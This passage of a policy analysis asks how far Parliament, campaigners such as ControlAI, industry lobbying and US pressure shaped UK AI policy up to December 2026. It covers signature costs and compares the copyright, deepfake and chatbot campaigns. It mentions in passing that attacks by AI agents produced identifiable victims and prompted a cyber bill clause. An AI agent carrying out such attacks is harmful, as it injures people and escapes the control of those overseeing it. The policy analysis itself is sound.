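ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures. It recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Zero Hour may also have been more efficient, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament. The Big Ask has the highest rate, but its supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

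#### What did it cost?

The evaluation recommends more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence, but it measures efficiency in staff time, not money. If each member of staff cost £80,000 a year, three advisers would cost £240,000 a year, or about £2,600 a signature. Including all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff would raise this to between about £7,700 and £12,800 a signature, though some of them worked on other things, such as media coverage and campaigns abroad.

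Even an accurate price would not show whether the money was well spent, because donors are paying to reduce risk, not to collect signatures. They would need to know how much the campaign raised the chance of a law. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* calls this the counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the lobbying. Even a slightly higher chance of a good law could make a hundred signatures a bargain, but they would be worthless if ministers would have done the same anyway.

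#### Weaknesses the evaluators admit

The evaluators acknowledge an obvious potential conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They also accept that direct briefings may not be the best method overall, since the campaigns that changed the law or the constitution had also built public support. They write that it "remains to be seen" whether the signatures will lead to policy.

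The Big Ask, a climate campaign, is a useful benchmark for ControlAI's progress. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, while ControlAI had no government bill after two years. But about 200,000 people had written to their MPs about the climate, and more than 100 organisations had joined the Big Ask. ControlAI had little public pressure behind it and was raising a much less familiar issue.

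ControlAI says its work led to the two Lords debates in January 2026, and the campaign also contributed a lot to the bill and the September letter. The campaign has affected Parliament, but the evaluation has little evidence on whether it influenced the government, other than that ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office.

Other people who worry about advanced AI doubt the strategy. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* wrote that it was still unclear whether campaigning for a moratorium on superintelligence was more effective than building support for AISI and better testing. Events since then slightly support the commenter's doubts. The government refused to ban superintelligence but gave AISI a larger role and more money. However, campaigning for a ban may have made this milder policy look reasonable.

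### When Parliament did change AI law

#### Copyright

In 2025 Baroness Kidron sought to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data, to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Peers voted for versions of this amendment several times in May and June, once by 272 to 125, but the Commons removed them each time, and the Lords gave way in June.

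Ministers made some concessions. They agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months of the bill becoming law. They also dropped their stated preference for an opt-out, which would have let developers train on any work unless its owner objected.

This campaign had nearly everything ControlAI lacked. Musicians and authors could point to their own work in the training data, famous artists such as Elton John supported them, and the creative industries employ more than two million people. Peers could also amend a government bill that ministers badly wanted to pass. The campaign still did not win a binding duty on developers, which suggests that supporters of frontier rules would need more than a bill to amend.

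#### Sexual deepfakes

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had more success with the same bill. She had proposed making it a crime to create a sexually explicit image of an adult without consent, at first in a private member's bill. Ministers planned a similar offence but wanted prosecutors to have to prove a motive, such as causing distress. After pressure from Owen and other peers, the final offence was based on a lack of consent instead.

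Victims could describe what had happened to them, and women's organisations campaigned alongside them. Large AI developers also had little reason to oppose the offence, because it punishes the person who makes or requests the image.

#### Chatbots

Rules for chatbots are a harder test, because they do impose duties on AI companies. The Online Safety Act already covered some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but not every private conversation with a chatbot. Kidron and others had complained about this gap. In February 2026, soon after the scandal over Grok, ministers promised to close it by amending the Crime and Policing Bill so that all chatbots would have to follow the rules on illegal content.

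Public anger and a suitable bill can therefore overcome the government's reluctance to regulate AI companies. But the new duties concerned content that was already illegal, so they were easy to define and hard to oppose. A minister who wants to regulate superintelligence has to ask companies to accept a burden now to prevent a harm that has not happened, without agreement on exactly what the law should cover.

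Frontier rules began to look more like these successful cases in autumn 2026. Attacks by AI agents had produced identifiable victims, and Parliament could amend the cyber bill. Ministers then proposed the October clause, though they did so before peers could force them to. Frontier rules still lack a large organised group with its own stake in the result, like authors or the victims of deepfakes.

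### Pressure against new rules

The AI industry had access to ministers well beyond the technology department. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, across all departments. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind alone had more meetings than all non-industry groups combined. Twelve AI organisations had also hired outside lobbyists, with Meta and Microsoft each using three firms.

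These figures leave out informal contacts and the companies' own lobbying staff, so the true imbalance may be larger. But Labour already had its own reasons to favour the industry. LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* (2025) describes the government as relying on technology to bring growth later in the parliament, after unpopular spending cuts. Ministers with that plan might resist new rules even without being lobbied.

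Not all the companies oppose rules, and by November some of their leaders were telling Burnham that governments should intervene. The companies may still have influenced the kind of intervention he chose. His principles of openness and outside checks are much easier for a company to accept than a licence it could lose.

The evidence of pressure from Washington is stronger for early 2025 than for late 2026. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, officially because it was too vague on global governance and security. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Burley argued in the Spectator that Labour had "subcontracted" its position to Vance, but this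 is an opinion piece. Ministers who wanted growth might also have delayed the bill anyway.

The United States has also used a technology agreement as leverage against Britain. In December 2025 it suspended the agreement over trade disputes that included food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies. A British minister could reasonably fear the same response to a frontier AI law. When Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a more difficult international situation. His choice of an international agreement over a British law suits that position, because it lets him respond to public concern without confronting the United States alone.

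### Agenda, wording, spending and law

Parliament probably had a modest influence on the **agenda**. Sobel's bill and the September letter forced the government to state a position on superintelligence, and the letter called for a G20 effort shortly before Burnham promised one. Incidents and warnings from inside the industry probably mattered more, because AI had remained a low priority for months after the campaign gathered most of its signatures. Public concern was also rising, but voters were probably not the reason for the change, since hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem in August.

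AISI had the clearest influence on wording, since Burnham quoted its letter and repeated its main concern. The business committee may have helped make independent checks and incident reports seem like obvious demands, but those ideas were already widespread. There is no good evidence that polls affected the wording.

There is even less evidence that campaigners or polls affected **spending**. The money went to testing and cyber defence, and ministers had other reasons to fund these, namely AISI's advice and a growing number of attacks.

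By early December 2026, neither public opinion nor backbench pressure had produced a binding legal duty written for frontier developers. The October clause may become the first, but it looks more like a response to attacks by AI agents than a concession to Parliament. Parliamentarians have had more success with other AI laws. They clearly changed the offence on sexual deepfakes and probably sped up the promise on chatbots. On copyright, they won two documents and a retreat from the opt-out.
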